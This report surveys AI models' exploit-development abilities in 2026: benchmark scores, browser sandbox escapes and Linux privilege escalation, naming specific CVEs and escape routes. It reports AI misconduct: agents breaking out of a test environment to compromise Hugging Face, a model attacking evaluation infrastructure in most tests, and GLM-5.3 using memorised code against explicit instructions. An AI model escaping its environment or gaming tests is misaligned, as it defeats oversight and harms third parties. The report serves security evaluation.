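
The lower count measures whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, which a defender needs to know when deciding how urgently to fix it. The higher count is closer to what an attacker cares about, because an attacker can use any flaw that works. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 31% on the lower count but only 8% on the higher one.

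The ranking also depends on the target. Mythos Preview was well ahead on user programs and V8, while GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many kernel tasks and still solved more of them with mitigations on. Together, the models solved 239 tasks when Wang and colleagues included some longer runs. An attacker with access to several models could therefore do more than any one model's score suggests.

### The scores in autumn 2026

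Within four months, one model had achieved the maximum score on ExploitBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. This means Astra ran code of its choosing on every one of the 41 tasks in at least one of five attempts. MindStudio, a software company, listed summer scores of 78.0 for Anthropic's Fable 5, 76.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 54.4 for the open-weight model GLM-5.3.

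Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. That is about 381 of the 898 tasks, compared with the 239 that all the earlier models had solved together. The comparison is rough because published ExploitGym scores do not all come from the same set-up. Machine Heart reports that GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%, or 233 tasks, while Wang and colleagues counted 120. If Machine Heart's figure includes every captured flag, that would explain most of the gap, since GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in Wang and colleagues' tests. More time or more attempts could explain the rest. Machine Heart puts GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version, at 39.5%.

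Percentages on ExploitBench also need careful reading because they include partial credit. Reaching the patched code and triggering the flaw account for five of the 16 capabilities, so a model that did only this on every task would score 31%. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2% in MindStudio's list. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when the American and British AI safety institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 tasks. The strongest proprietary models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

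Finding and exploiting flaws remain partly separate skills. Anthropic reports that its general-purpose model Claude Opus 5 improved at finding flaws but was substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic also reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, did much better than Opus 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

### Defences, time and repeated attempts

Switching mitigations off has the largest visible effect on a score. With the V8 sandbox off, an exploit doesn't have to cross the barrier that stopped almost every public model. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 exploited 27 V8 flaws with mitigations off, but only three of them with mitigations on. On ExploitBench, where mitigations are always on, it exploited one, and only with OpenAI's own coding tool. Cheng and colleagues, using the public leaderboard, credit it with two.

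Wang and colleagues describe a case in which an automated tool had found a flaw that crashed only a special debugging version of V8. The same input caused only a harmless error message in the ordinary version. Starting from a five-line input, GPT-5.4 worked out what was wrong, built one primitive after another and ran its own code. It could no longer run its code when the researchers turned the defences back on. This was impressive reasoning about an unfamiliar program, but it was not yet an attack on a browser.

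The tests with mitigations on probably understate what the models could do, because Wang and colleagues repeated only the tasks that a model had already solved with mitigations off. This excluded any task that a model had failed the first time by bad luck.

The two benchmarks also limit effort differently. ExploitGym sets a two-hour limit, which resembles the constraint on a real attacker but penalises a model whose provider responds slowly. Lee and Brumley limit turns instead for this reason, and note that the average number of turns in ExploitGym varied about eightfold between models. Slow service explains only part of that variation. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after an average of 14 minutes, often because it had concluded that the flaw was unexploitable.

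The amount of work in a turn also varies. Some models write up to three times as much per turn as others, and the instructions in ExploitBench encourage models to use several tools at once. The cost of a run varies even more, averaging $204 for Mythos Preview, $51 for GPT-5.5 and less than $1 for the cheapest models.

When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well beyond two hours. Mythos Preview's score of 157 therefore depends partly on the time limit.

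The number of attempts matters as much as their length. Suppose a model can exploit a flaw one time in three. The chance that it succeeds at least once is:

- in one attempt, as in ExploitGym: 1/3, or 33%
- in three attempts, as in Lee and Brumley's main results: 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%
- in five attempts, as in OpenAI's tests of Astra: 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%

The model's skill is the same in all three cases. Pooling attempts is a reasonable way to test whether a model can do something at all, but it overstates how reliably the model does it. Mythos Preview was fairly consistent in ExploitBench, succeeding in two of the three runs on the typical flaw that it exploited.

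### The harness and the safeguards

A model's score also depends on its harness. With coaching, GPT-5.5 built a primitive inside the V8 sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13 without it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical failures ended some runs early. Mythos Preview hardly changed, averaging 9.55 of the 16 capabilities on the May leaderboard without coaching and 9.90 with it, according to The Decoder.

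With Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-5.5 finished the one exploit it had nearly completed without the tool, and the average cost of a run fell from $51 to $10. Lee and Brumley conclude that a good harness saves time and money but adds little new ability. Their evidence is narrow, since they tested only one company's tool with one model, and later sections of this report cover much more elaborate harnesses. ExploitGym runs each model in a coding tool, usually one made by the model's developer, so its scores measure the model and the tool together.

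Models may also receive different instructions. Cheng and colleagues write that all models in ExploitGym received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an extra instruction file. Epoch AI adds that some early assessments of Mythos Preview were of a version older than the April 2026 one, so results reported under the same name may come from different models.

Most of these scores come from models tested without their usual protections. Wang and colleagues ran their tests under programmes that let approved researchers switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. GPT-5.4 still refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. These refusals count as failures, although they don't measure skill. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools.

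### Who decides whether a model succeeded?

ExploitGym needs a judge because the flag shows only that a model gained unauthorized privileges, not how it did so. Wang and colleagues compared two AI judges with human experts on 58 exploits. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the experts on all 58. The Claude Opus 4.6 judge agreed on 56, and both times it was wrong, it gave credit for exploiting an unrelated flaw. For most models, the researchers used both judges and had people review disagreements. They used only the Claude judge for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic ran.

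The Claude judge's errors probably have a small effect on the success count. It wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw, or about 7%. At that rate, around five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would have been wrongly accepted, though 28 cases are too few for a firm estimate.

Lee and Brumley do not use model judges because, they argue, such judges introduce errors that depend on the model. Their checks test what an exploit can do more strictly than how it does it. OpenAI describes a run in which Astra received CVE-2023-6702 and failed to exploit it. Astra then achieved code execution by exploiting another old flaw from memory, CVE-2024-0517, which was also present in that version of V8. ExploitGym's judge should reject such an exploit, whereas ExploitBench's top check tests only whether the code ran.

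OpenAI found a related problem in SEC-bench Pro, which tests how well models find flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. The public grader could not reliably identify the source code that caused a crash, which capped the score a model could reach. OpenAI added an AI agent to trace the cause. A program can confirm that something happened more reliably than a model can, but finding out why often takes some judgement.

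A model might also attack the test itself. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their ExploitGym environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a later evaluation that used the benchmark's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. Benchmark designers now have to treat the model as a possible attacker, and a flag alone is weaker evidence of skill than before.

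### Memorised answers

Both benchmarks use publicly known flaws, and some of these have published explanations and exploits that a model may have seen in training. ExploitGym largely cuts off internet access, which limits what a model can look up but doesn't remove what it learned in training.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, code that GLM-5.3 reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some of these runs the remembered code provided an early clue, while in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so some runs might have succeeded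 without it.

In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used that code to reach correct answers. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code.

These tests concerned finding flaws, so the 80% does not carry over to exploit development. ExploitBench gives the model the patch, which largely reveals where the flaw is, so a model would benefit mainly from remembering how someone else exploited it. Lee and Brumley argue that copying a published exploit with its fixed addresses fails because the grader changes the memory layout. They saw models reuse general techniques from their training, as a human researcher would, and they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case. Their choice of flaws makes memorisation possible. They say all 41 were reported in 2024 or later, but one of them,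 CVE-2023-6702, has a 2023 number.

Mythos Preview's work on that same flaw is good evidence that it can do more than recall existing exploits. The known public exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Lee had once privately discussed the approach it used with the author of the original exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information about the technique.

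OpenAI shared the concern about Astra's perfect score and assembled 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's drop from 100% does not measure memorisation, because OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of code execution, while the older score pools five attempts. The newer flaws may also be harder. Still, 39.0% is the better guide to how Astra handles a flaw it has not seen, and the gap between the two models is proportionally much wider than on the old flaws. During this test Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits.

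### What the benchmarks leave out

Neither benchmark includes the browser's process sandbox. Both run V8 in a small standalone program, which OpenAI points out is "not a full Chrome renderer". Success at the top tier of ExploitBench corresponds to taking over a renderer process, which Cheng and colleagues compare to controlling a whole browser tab. Even a score of 100% on ExploitBench therefore does not directly measure whether a model can escape Chrome's sandbox.

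ExploitGym's kernel tasks come closer to testing privilege escalation. The model must escape a restricted process and gain real root rights, but it starts out able to run ordinary programs on the machine, which gives it far more freedom than a web page has. All of the kernel tasks use Linux, and Wang and colleagues list Windows, iOS and Android among the systems they do not cover. That is a serious gap for sandbox escapes, which often depend on a particular operating system.

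Both benchmarks also give the model a flaw to start from, so they do not measure its ability to find one. Some of ExploitGym's 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the highest achievable score is unknown. Lee and Brumley add that ExploitBench does not test whether an exploit works when the attacker is unsure which version the victim runs, or whether it avoids detection.

Irregular's FrontierCyber test starts closer to these conditions. It uses real software and hardware and sets a goal, such as gaining control of a device, without planting a flaw or preparing a route. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's successes involved browsers and mobile phones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* states that most medium and hard challenges remained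 unsolved and that neither model solved any in the top category. According to Gooding, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

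## How far have models got with browser sandbox escape?

At the start of 2026, language models could find flaws in browsers but could rarely exploit them. By October, people working with models had built several attacks that began with a web page and ended with code running outside Chrome's process sandbox. The cases are easy to confuse because most of the Chrome demonstrations end by opening the Calculator app, which security researchers use as harmless proof that an exploit can start programs on a victim's computer. That proof is much weaker if the demonstration ran without the process sandbox.

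### The Firefox engine test

Over two weeks early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Anthropic's researchers then had the model try to exploit the flaws it had found, and it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas et al., 2026) describes one of these successes, an attack on Firefox's JavaScript engine, and notes that Opus 4.6 was not yet writing full exploit chains that escape the browser's sandbox.

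After Mozilla released the fixes, Anthropic turned the exercise into a repeatable test. It gave models 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. It also gave them a standalone copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine, inside software that imitated the browser's content process. To pass, a model had to run code that read a secret and copied it somewhere else.

Mythos Preview passed 181 times, according to Carlini and colleagues. In another 29 attempts it gained control of a register, one of the small slots in which a processor holds the values it is working on, but did not get as far as a working exploit. Tom's Hardware gives these results as 72.4% and 11.6%, which implies 250 attempts:

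181 ÷ 250 = 72.4%

29 ÷ 250 = 11.6%

The larger figure is the share of attempts that succeeded. Tom's Hardware wrongly describes it as the share of the flaws Mythos Preview identified that it turned into exploits, but Opus 4.6 had identified the flaws. With 250 attempts and only 50 categories of crash, a model could succeed many times by exploiting the same flaw. The result therefore doesn't mean that Mythos Preview can exploit nearly three-quarters of the flaws it comes across.

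The test also left out the process sandbox and Firefox's other layered defences. Anthropic had already warned in March that Opus 4.6's exploits were "crude" for this reason, and that those defences would have been effective against them. The omission matters for this task because the sandbox stops a content process from copying a file to another place by itself. An attacker using one of these exploits on a real copy of Firefox would still need a sandbox escape.

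Doubters of Mythos have a solid objection about the sandbox, which is that a success rate measured on a bare JavaScript engine can't show how often an attack on an ordinary Firefox user would work. The security company Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* reports that some people dismissed the Mythos announcement in April as fearmongering for marketing, or as an attempt to pass off a shortage of computing power as caution. Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla reported that an early version of Mythos Preview had helped it fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150, twelve times as many as Opus 4.6 had found. Expert Insights' *Claude's Mythos Model Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) covered the news under a headline that described critics as still unconvinced. The 271 flaws are good evidence that the model can find mistakes, but they don't answer the objection about the sandbox.

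The comparison between the two models is more reliable. Opus 4.6 succeeded in roughly 1% of attempts or fewer, and Mythos Preview in 72.4%. Both were tested without the sandbox, so its absence can't explain the gap. The set-ups may have differed in other ways, since Anthropic only formalised the test after Opus 4.6's attempts, but such differences seem unlikely to explain a seventyfold improvement.

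### Mythos Preview's four-flaw exploit

Carlini and colleagues make a much larger claim in the same April post, that in one case Mythos Preview combined four flaws into a browser exploit that escaped "both renderer and OS sandboxes". They also write that every exploit they discuss worked against a system with all its defences on. That can't be true of the Firefox test, so its 181 successes have to be judged separately from the four-flaw exploit.

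Anthropic withheld almost everything that would let an outsider check the claim. It did not name the browser, the version, the faulty components or the techniques, because the makers had not yet fixed any of the flaws. Instead, it published hashes, which are short strings calculated from documents. Nobody can recover a document's text from its hash. When Anthropic releases the documents, which it promised to do within 135 days of reporting each flaw, anyone can recalculate the hashes and confirm that Anthropic held the same text in April. This won't show that the exploits described in the documents work.

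The post is also unclear about how much of the escape was the model's own work. It lists a browser exploit that ends in a sandbox escape among the things Mythos Preview wrote autonomously, but elsewhere explains that Anthropic's researchers "worked with" the model to make its browser exploits more serious. That work produced the chain that let a web page write to the kernel and another exploit that let a hostile site read a visitor's data from a different site, such as a bank. Carlini and colleagues don't say whether the four-flaw exploit is one of these.

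Later evidence supported parts of the claim. In the ExploitBench tests published in May, Mythos Preview got past the V8 sandbox on about half of the flaws. In June, Anthropic reported that the model had built eight working code-execution exploits from 18 recent Firefox security patches. Neither result demonstrated an escape from the process sandbox. For the first half of 2026, the public evidence that a model could write such an escape consisted mostly of Anthropic's own statements.

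### Hacktron's two Chrome experiments

Hacktron's researcher wrote the April post partly out of impatience with that argument, and tested a model that anyone could buy. The target was Discord, a chat application that runs on a built-in copy of Chrome, in this case Chrome 138, which was nine major versions behind the current one. Discord was also unusually easy to attack because its main window ran without a process sandbox, so an attacker needed only two flaws, one to corrupt memory in V8 and another to get past the V8 sandbox.

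In about a week, Claude Opus 4.6 combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit that opened Calculator. It used 2.3 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, at a cost of $2,283. It tried 27 approaches that failed over 22 sessions before finding one that worked, and the researcher spent about 20 hours getting it out of dead ends. A complete attack on Discord would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website to deliver the exploit.

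Hacktron also listed four other desktop applications built on old versions of Chrome, including Slack, Notion and Anthropic's own Claude Desktop. All four had the process sandbox on. The researcher thought escaping it was possible in theory, since suitable flaws were already public, but had run out of patience with guiding the model, so this April attempt with a public model stopped at the process sandbox.

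The July experiment, described in Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, used a much newer target, the version of V8 in Chrome 149, which the researcher was using at the time. The models could read V8's recent security fixes and had to turn them into an exploit. Grok 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its medium setting leaked memory addresses but couldn't read and write freely outside the V8 sandbox, and the researcher stopped them. GPT-5.6 Sol at its "Ultra" setting combined three flaws, all in V8, and opened Calculator after three days, at a cost of $1,596.89.

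In July, Sol Ultra and the 74 helper agents it started read about 2.1 billion tokens, close to the 2.3 billion of the April run. The July run cost 30% less, took less than half the time, needed only limited nudges from the researcher and succeeded against a far more recent engine. Hacktron reports that earlier models would keep pursuing one promising approach, while Sol Ultra usually went back to other options once the evidence turned against an idea.

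The July result was a full renderer exploit, though Hacktron's post also describes it, inaccurately, as "a full Chrome chain". The researcher's three stages were controlling memory inside the V8 sandbox, escaping that sandbox and running a native command. None of them was an escape from the process sandbox, which would normally stop a renderer from starting another program, so Calculator presumably opened with that sandbox switched off. One successful run, on flaws that V8's developers had already found and fixed, is weak evidence for the researcher's conclusion that exploit development is "largely a solved problem" for anyone with enough computing power and a stronger model.

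### Calif and XBOW

Two other teams attacked Chrome with the process sandbox in place, and Google paid both of them.

*Journey to Root, Episode I*, by the security company Calif, describes a chain of five flaws that starts in V8 and ends in Chrome's GPU process, which drives the graphics chip. Chrome restricts this process less tightly than a renderer because it has to communicate with graphics drivers. Calif demonstrated the full chain on Windows. On Linux, where the defences around the GPU process are harder to defeat, it demonstrated the attack on that process separately, using a new technique.

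Calif found the first flaw in March 2026, began assembling the chain in April and had a reliable exploit in the first week of June, after three months of part-time work. The team used Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and reports that AI sped up nearly every stage. Because the team mixed these tools, the result can't be credited to any one model. Google's reward programme for Chrome flaws paid Calif $117,000 in total.

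XBOW, a start-up that builds automated security-testing tools, worked much faster two months later. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) recounts how XBOW's team combined three zero-days between 2 and 7 August to attack an official copy of Chrome Beta, the version Google releases for testing before the main one. The flaws were in Maglev, one of V8's compilers, in the code that decodes animated WebP images, and in Crashpad, which collects information when Chrome crashes. A web page opened Calculator from the crash handler, which runs outside the sandbox. This gives an attacker the user's rights, but not control of Windows itself.

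GPT-5.6 Sol did the searching, testing and most of the building, while XBOW's researchers chose the targets and decided which parts to join. The team ran separate efforts in parallel rather than asking one agent for a finished exploit. These efforts covered a broad search for flaws, memory corruption in V8, escape from the V8 sandbox, escape from the process sandbox, and combining the stages. The team also kept backup routes and built the stages so that it could replace one without redoing the others.

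Dolan-Gavitt estimates from the team's logs that model usage over the six days cost about $40,000. Google paid $250,000, the first reward of that size under rules it had introduced in April. The reward was about six times the estimated cost, which excludes the salaries of the people involved.

Dolan-Gavitt writes that before language models, a chain like the one completed in six days would have taken four people six to nine months. XBOW's first submission to Google, made earlier with AI, took two months. This is the better comparison because the same team was doing the same kind of work, and it suggests that part of the speed in August came from practice. According to Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile*, Dolan-Gavitt warned that the team had used a good deal of human expertise and judgement, and that nobody should conclude that a model could repeat the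 attack without specialists.

Even so, the XBOW chain is better evidence about models and the process sandbox than anything published before it. All three flaws were unknown when the team found them, so the model could not have remembered an exploit for them or read a fix. The browser was an unmodified Google build, and Google accepted the chain as complete. IlSoftware.it's *Chrome violato in 6 giorni con l'AI* reports that fixes reached users in August and September, and that Chrome 153 and later are safe from this attack. According to Playtech, XBOW estimated that the attack could have reached around a billion people using Chrome on Windows, and saw no sign that anyone had used it.

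### Anthropic's October report

By autumn Anthropic was willing to name the components involved. Its *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October, describes five attack chains that the company built over several months with an unreleased research model. Two target browsers, Chrome and Safari, and the others target Android, Windows and Linux.

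The Chrome attack combined four flaws on a Mac. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026), flaws in V8 and the V8 sandbox gave the attacker control of the renderer. The attack then left the process sandbox through CacheStorage, where websites keep files for later use, and FedCM, which lets people sign in to one site with an account from another. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* reports that the browser was in its standard configuration and that the victim had to do nothing after the page loaded. Punto Informatico's *Claude ha hackerato Chrome, Safari e Android in pochi secondi* reports that Calculator opened within seconds.

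Anthropic says the model worked from brief instructions with little human help, but Punto Informatico points out that the company doesn't explain what its researchers contributed at each step.

The chain was only a small part of what the model found in Chrome. Google assigned 62 CVEs to flaws Anthropic reported and had fixed them all by Chrome 156. Of these, 13 are sandbox escapes and 21 could be used to take over a renderer. All 62 carry one of Google's two highest severity ratings. Outsiders can check some of this, because the list of fixes in Chrome 156, released on 20 October, credits Anthropic researchers "assisted by Claude" for several flaws, according to IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic Claude trova e concatena exploit reali contro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows*.

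The number of escapes matters more than the number of flaws. In Operation ForumTroll, Google stopped the whole attack by fixing one escape. That works when the attackers have only one way out. Someone who held all of Anthropic's findings before the fixes could in principle have paired any of the 21 renderer flaws with any of the 13 escapes:

21 × 13 = 273 possible pairs

Many of those pairs would fail because the flaws affect different versions and operating systems, and a flaw in V8 usually also needs a bypass of the V8 sandbox. Anthropic has described one finished chain, not 273. But fixing one escape does much less to stop an attacker who has a dozen others. XBOW's team had prepared for the same problem on a smaller scale by developing backup routes.

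Anthropic's Safari attack stayed inside the sandbox. The model combined several flaws to gain full access to the memory Safari uses for a page, then disabled the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. A hostile site could then read the visitor's browsing history and cookies, and send requests to other sites as if the visitor had made them. Cookies often keep people signed in, so this could expose their email or bank account. According to IlSoftware.it, the attack did this without running any code of the attacker's choosing. Apple fixed the main flaw in iOS and iPadOS 26.5.2 and credited Anthropic's researchers and Claude, according to Mynavi News.

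Measuring progress only by escapes from the process sandbox can understate the importance of this attack. The sandbox protects a computer's files and programs, but much of what people want to protect is now on websites. An attacker who can read every site a person is signed in to may have little need for the files. The April exploit, in a browser Anthropic did not name, had the same effect by letting one site read another's data.

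### The cases by layers passed

The table puts the attacks in order of how far into the computer they reached. Costs cover only the charges for using the models.

| Attack | Target | Process sandbox | Flaws joined | Where it ended | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Firefox test | Engine of Firefox 147 | Absent | Supplied by the researchers | Code running in the engine | 250 attempts |
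| Anthropic, October | Safari | Present, not passed | Several | Other websites' data | Part of several months' work |
| Hacktron, July | Chrome 149 | No escape attempted | 3 | Code running in the renderer | 3 days, $1,597 |
| Hacktron, April | Chrome 138, as used in Discord | Absent | 2 | Code running in the renderer | 1 week, $2,283 |
| Calif, June | Chrome on Windows | Passed | 5 | GPU process | 3 months part-time |
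| XBOW, August | Chrome Beta on Windows | Passed | 3 | Crash handler, outside the sandbox | 6 days, about $40,000 |
| Anthropic, October | Chrome on macOS | Passed | 4 | Code running outside the sandbox | Part of several months' work |
| Mythos Preview, April | Unnamed browser | Passed | 4 | Outside the sandbox | Part of about a month's work |
| Mythos Preview with researchers, April | Unnamed browser and operating system | Passed | At least 3 | Kernel memory | Part of about a month's work |

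The costs in the last column are for very different jobs. XBOW spent 25 times as much as Hacktron did in July, but its agents had to find the flaws themselves and get past one more layer, while Hacktron's models started from published fixes. The number of flaws is also a poor measure of difficulty, because one flaw may give an attacker far more than another. XBOW escaped the sandbox with three, while Calif needed five to reach the GPU process.

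The three Chrome chains that escaped the process sandbox did so through code that is more trusted than the renderer and handles its input: the GPU process, the crash reporter, and the browser's storage and sign-in features. A confined renderer depends on such processes for almost everything, so a model has a lot of this code to read.

All the browser escapes that Google's analysts examined in 2025 depended on a particular operating system or piece of hardware. IlSoftware.it reports that XBOW's route through Crashpad likewise depended on a particular feature of Windows. CacheStorage and FedCM, by contrast, are parts of Chrome itself. If models are good at finding flaws in code like this, an escape may no longer be tied to one operating system, although an attacker would still have to adapt the exploit to each.

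Only the April chain that Anthropic's researchers built together with Mythos Preview went on from the browser to the kernel.

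## How far have models got with escalation to root?

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether language models can get from an ordinary account to root. The early tests used badly configured machines, where the model mainly had to notice an administrator's mistake. In 2026, models also began to exploit flaws in the Linux kernel, which had previously been work for specialists. In October, an unreleased Claude model gained root on a Linux server it could reach only over the network, though that was not a local privilege escalation.

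### Badly configured machines

*LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023) describes a set of Linux virtual machines, each with one planted weakness. On one machine, the ordinary user may run any command as root through sudo. On another, root's password is in a text file in the user's home folder, and on a third it is "root". The harness prompted the model for a command, ran it and passed back the output, repeating until the model had root or ran out of turns.

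Without hints, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo solved 33% of the 12 machines, or 66% when the harness also had it reflect on what it had learned so far, while professional human testers solved 75%. With hints, which named a part of the system to look at, such as sudo, but not what to do there, the model solved up to 83%. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026), which used the same machines, gives the human score with hints as 91%. At its best, the model was one machine behind the human testers, both with hints and without.

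In an earlier interview study by Happe and Cito, professional testers said they relied on weaknesses like these when escalating privileges. They used known flaws and insecure settings, and would never look for a new flaw because they had too little time.

Probst and colleagues wanted to know why small models did so much worse than GPT-4-Turbo. They tested two open models that run on a single consumer graphics card, Meta's Llama3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Each solved one of 12 machines. In the logs, the models repeated a few commands over and over, even when an earlier output already contained what they needed.

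The researchers changed the harness but not the models. Their most effective addition was a separate step in which the model analyses the last command's output before choosing the next command. They also tried making the model reason explicitly, looking up relevant passages in public guides to privilege escalation, giving the model a checklist, and shortening the record of past commands. The table shows the share of the 12 machines that each model solved in at least one of three runs.

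| Model | Original harness | With hints | With the new harness | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 8% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama3.1 70B | 17% | 33% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 25% | 42% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |

For the two small models, hints and the new harness each helped little on their own. The hints pointed to where the weakness was, but the models lacked the knowledge to exploit it. The new harness supplied some of that knowledge. With both, the small models matched GPT-4o, a much larger model, running with hints on the original harness. Hints could also hurt performance. After a hint that there might be "some bad sudo binaries", Llama3.1 8B found the faulty sudo rule but didn't use it, because it took the hint as a warning not to trust sudo.

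The 67% figure is optimistic because it counts a machine as solved if one run in three succeeded. The 17% is closer to what these models do unaided. Without hints, no model solved any of the three machines where the way in was leaked information, such as a password in the command history. Probst and colleagues conclude that the models had more trouble finding weaknesses than exploiting them. They expect newer models to score differently, because those models already do some of the reasoning that the harness added.

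### Mythos Preview and the Linux kernel

The hard part of exploiting a kernel flaw is building the exploit. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never built one by itself, according to Carlini and colleagues, but Mythos Preview did much better.

Anthropic reported in its April 2026 post that the model had autonomously written local privilege escalation exploits for Linux and other operating systems, and that some of the Linux exploits chained two, three or four flaws. The model bypassed KASLR and exploited race conditions. Exploiting race conditions is the more surprising result, because the 2025 survey by Kurmus and colleagues had found no system that automated it. As with the browser exploits, Anthropic withheld most details because software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found.

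Anthropic also ran a more systematic test, giving Mythos Preview a list of 100 publicly known Linux kernel flaws and asking it to pick the ones that looked exploitable. It picked 40, tried to write an escalation to root for each, and succeeded with more than half (at least 21). Nobody knows how many of the other 60 it could have exploited. FUZE and KOOBE had similar success rates on their own selections of flaws, but people had to build or finish those exploits, while Mythos Preview wrote its exploits itself.

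The share of flaws a model can exploit depends heavily on who picks them. In ExploitGym, where the researchers assigned the flaws, Mythos Preview solved 12 of 193 kernel tasks through the intended flaw. In Anthropic's test of 100 flaws, it could discard the least promising 60% before it started. Published exploits for some of those 100 flaws may also have been in its training data, which would make the test easier than working on a new flaw.

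### Flaws found with AI help

The best evidence on new flaws comes from people who used AI to look for them. In spring 2026, researchers disclosed a series of related Linux kernel flaws, starting with Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), that let an ordinary user become root.

Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory so that it doesn't have to read them from the disk each time. Copy Fail let users alter the copies of files they had no permission to change. Some of those files are programs that run as root, so a user who altered the copy of one could gain root access. The file on the disk doesn't change, so standard monitoring tools miss the attack. InfoQ (2026) reported in May that all the containers on a host share these copies, so an attacker in one container can affect all the others. This is a serious problem for services that run strangers' code in containers, including code written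 by AI agents.

Dirty Frag followed in May. It combines two flaws in the kernel's networking code, CVE-2026-43284 and CVE-2026-43500, and also corrupts files in memory. The Record reports that the details became public before the agreed date, so the researcher, Kim, published a full account before a patch existed. According to Kim, a reliable attack needs both flaws.

VulnCheck, a security company, counted at least five such Linux escalations and reports that many of the exploits came from AI-assisted work. It describes a pattern in which one AI-assisted discovery attracts a lot of attention, and other researchers then use AI to find similar flaws. In one case, a public exploit that seemed to target CVE-2026-46300 turned out to use a different, unreported flaw. Because VulnCheck attributes many of the exploits to AI-assisted work, but not all, the series is better evidence that AI speeds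 up the search for variants of a known flaw than that a model found any particular flaw by itself.

*When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) is by an intern at STAR Labs, a Singapore security company, who had not studied the Linux kernel before. AI helped the intern find CVE-2026-53264, a race condition in the code that schedules network packets, write a program that proved the flaw was real, and cut the time needed to win the race from more than 15 minutes to about five seconds. The finished exploit gained root on a CentOS 9 laptop in all ten runs, each in under two minutes.

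The intern chose how to get from the race condition to root and did the fine-tuning. The intern describes the AI as "still lacking in reasoning ability", with clear blind spots. The AI also did not remove two limits on the exploit. It works only if ordinary users can create their own user namespaces, a Linux feature that lets them act as administrator inside a restricted environment and so reach more of the kernel. It also depends on details of one kernel version, so an attacker would have to adapt it for others.

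The intern entered the exploit in a hacking contest, TyphoonPwn 2026, and was eighth in a queue of 11. Three others won all the prizes for Linux escalation before the intern's turn. Someone else had reported the same flaw two days before the contest. The flaw was two or three years old, and the intern wasn't surprised that someone else had found it, since AI had needed little guidance to find it. Linux's developers have since fixed it, although a CentOS 9 image from early July still seemed vulnerable. The intern then found two more exploitable flaws and turned one, CVE-2026-64300, into a reliable escalation.

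AI had a larger role in Tencent's *SCTPhantom* (2026), published in August. The flaw, CVE-2026-64564, had been for 18 years in the kernel's code for SCTP, a network protocol. A system called Corvus AI turned an initial finding into a reproducible vulnerability and demonstrated both an escalation to root and an escape from a container to the host. Linux's developers have fixed this flaw too.

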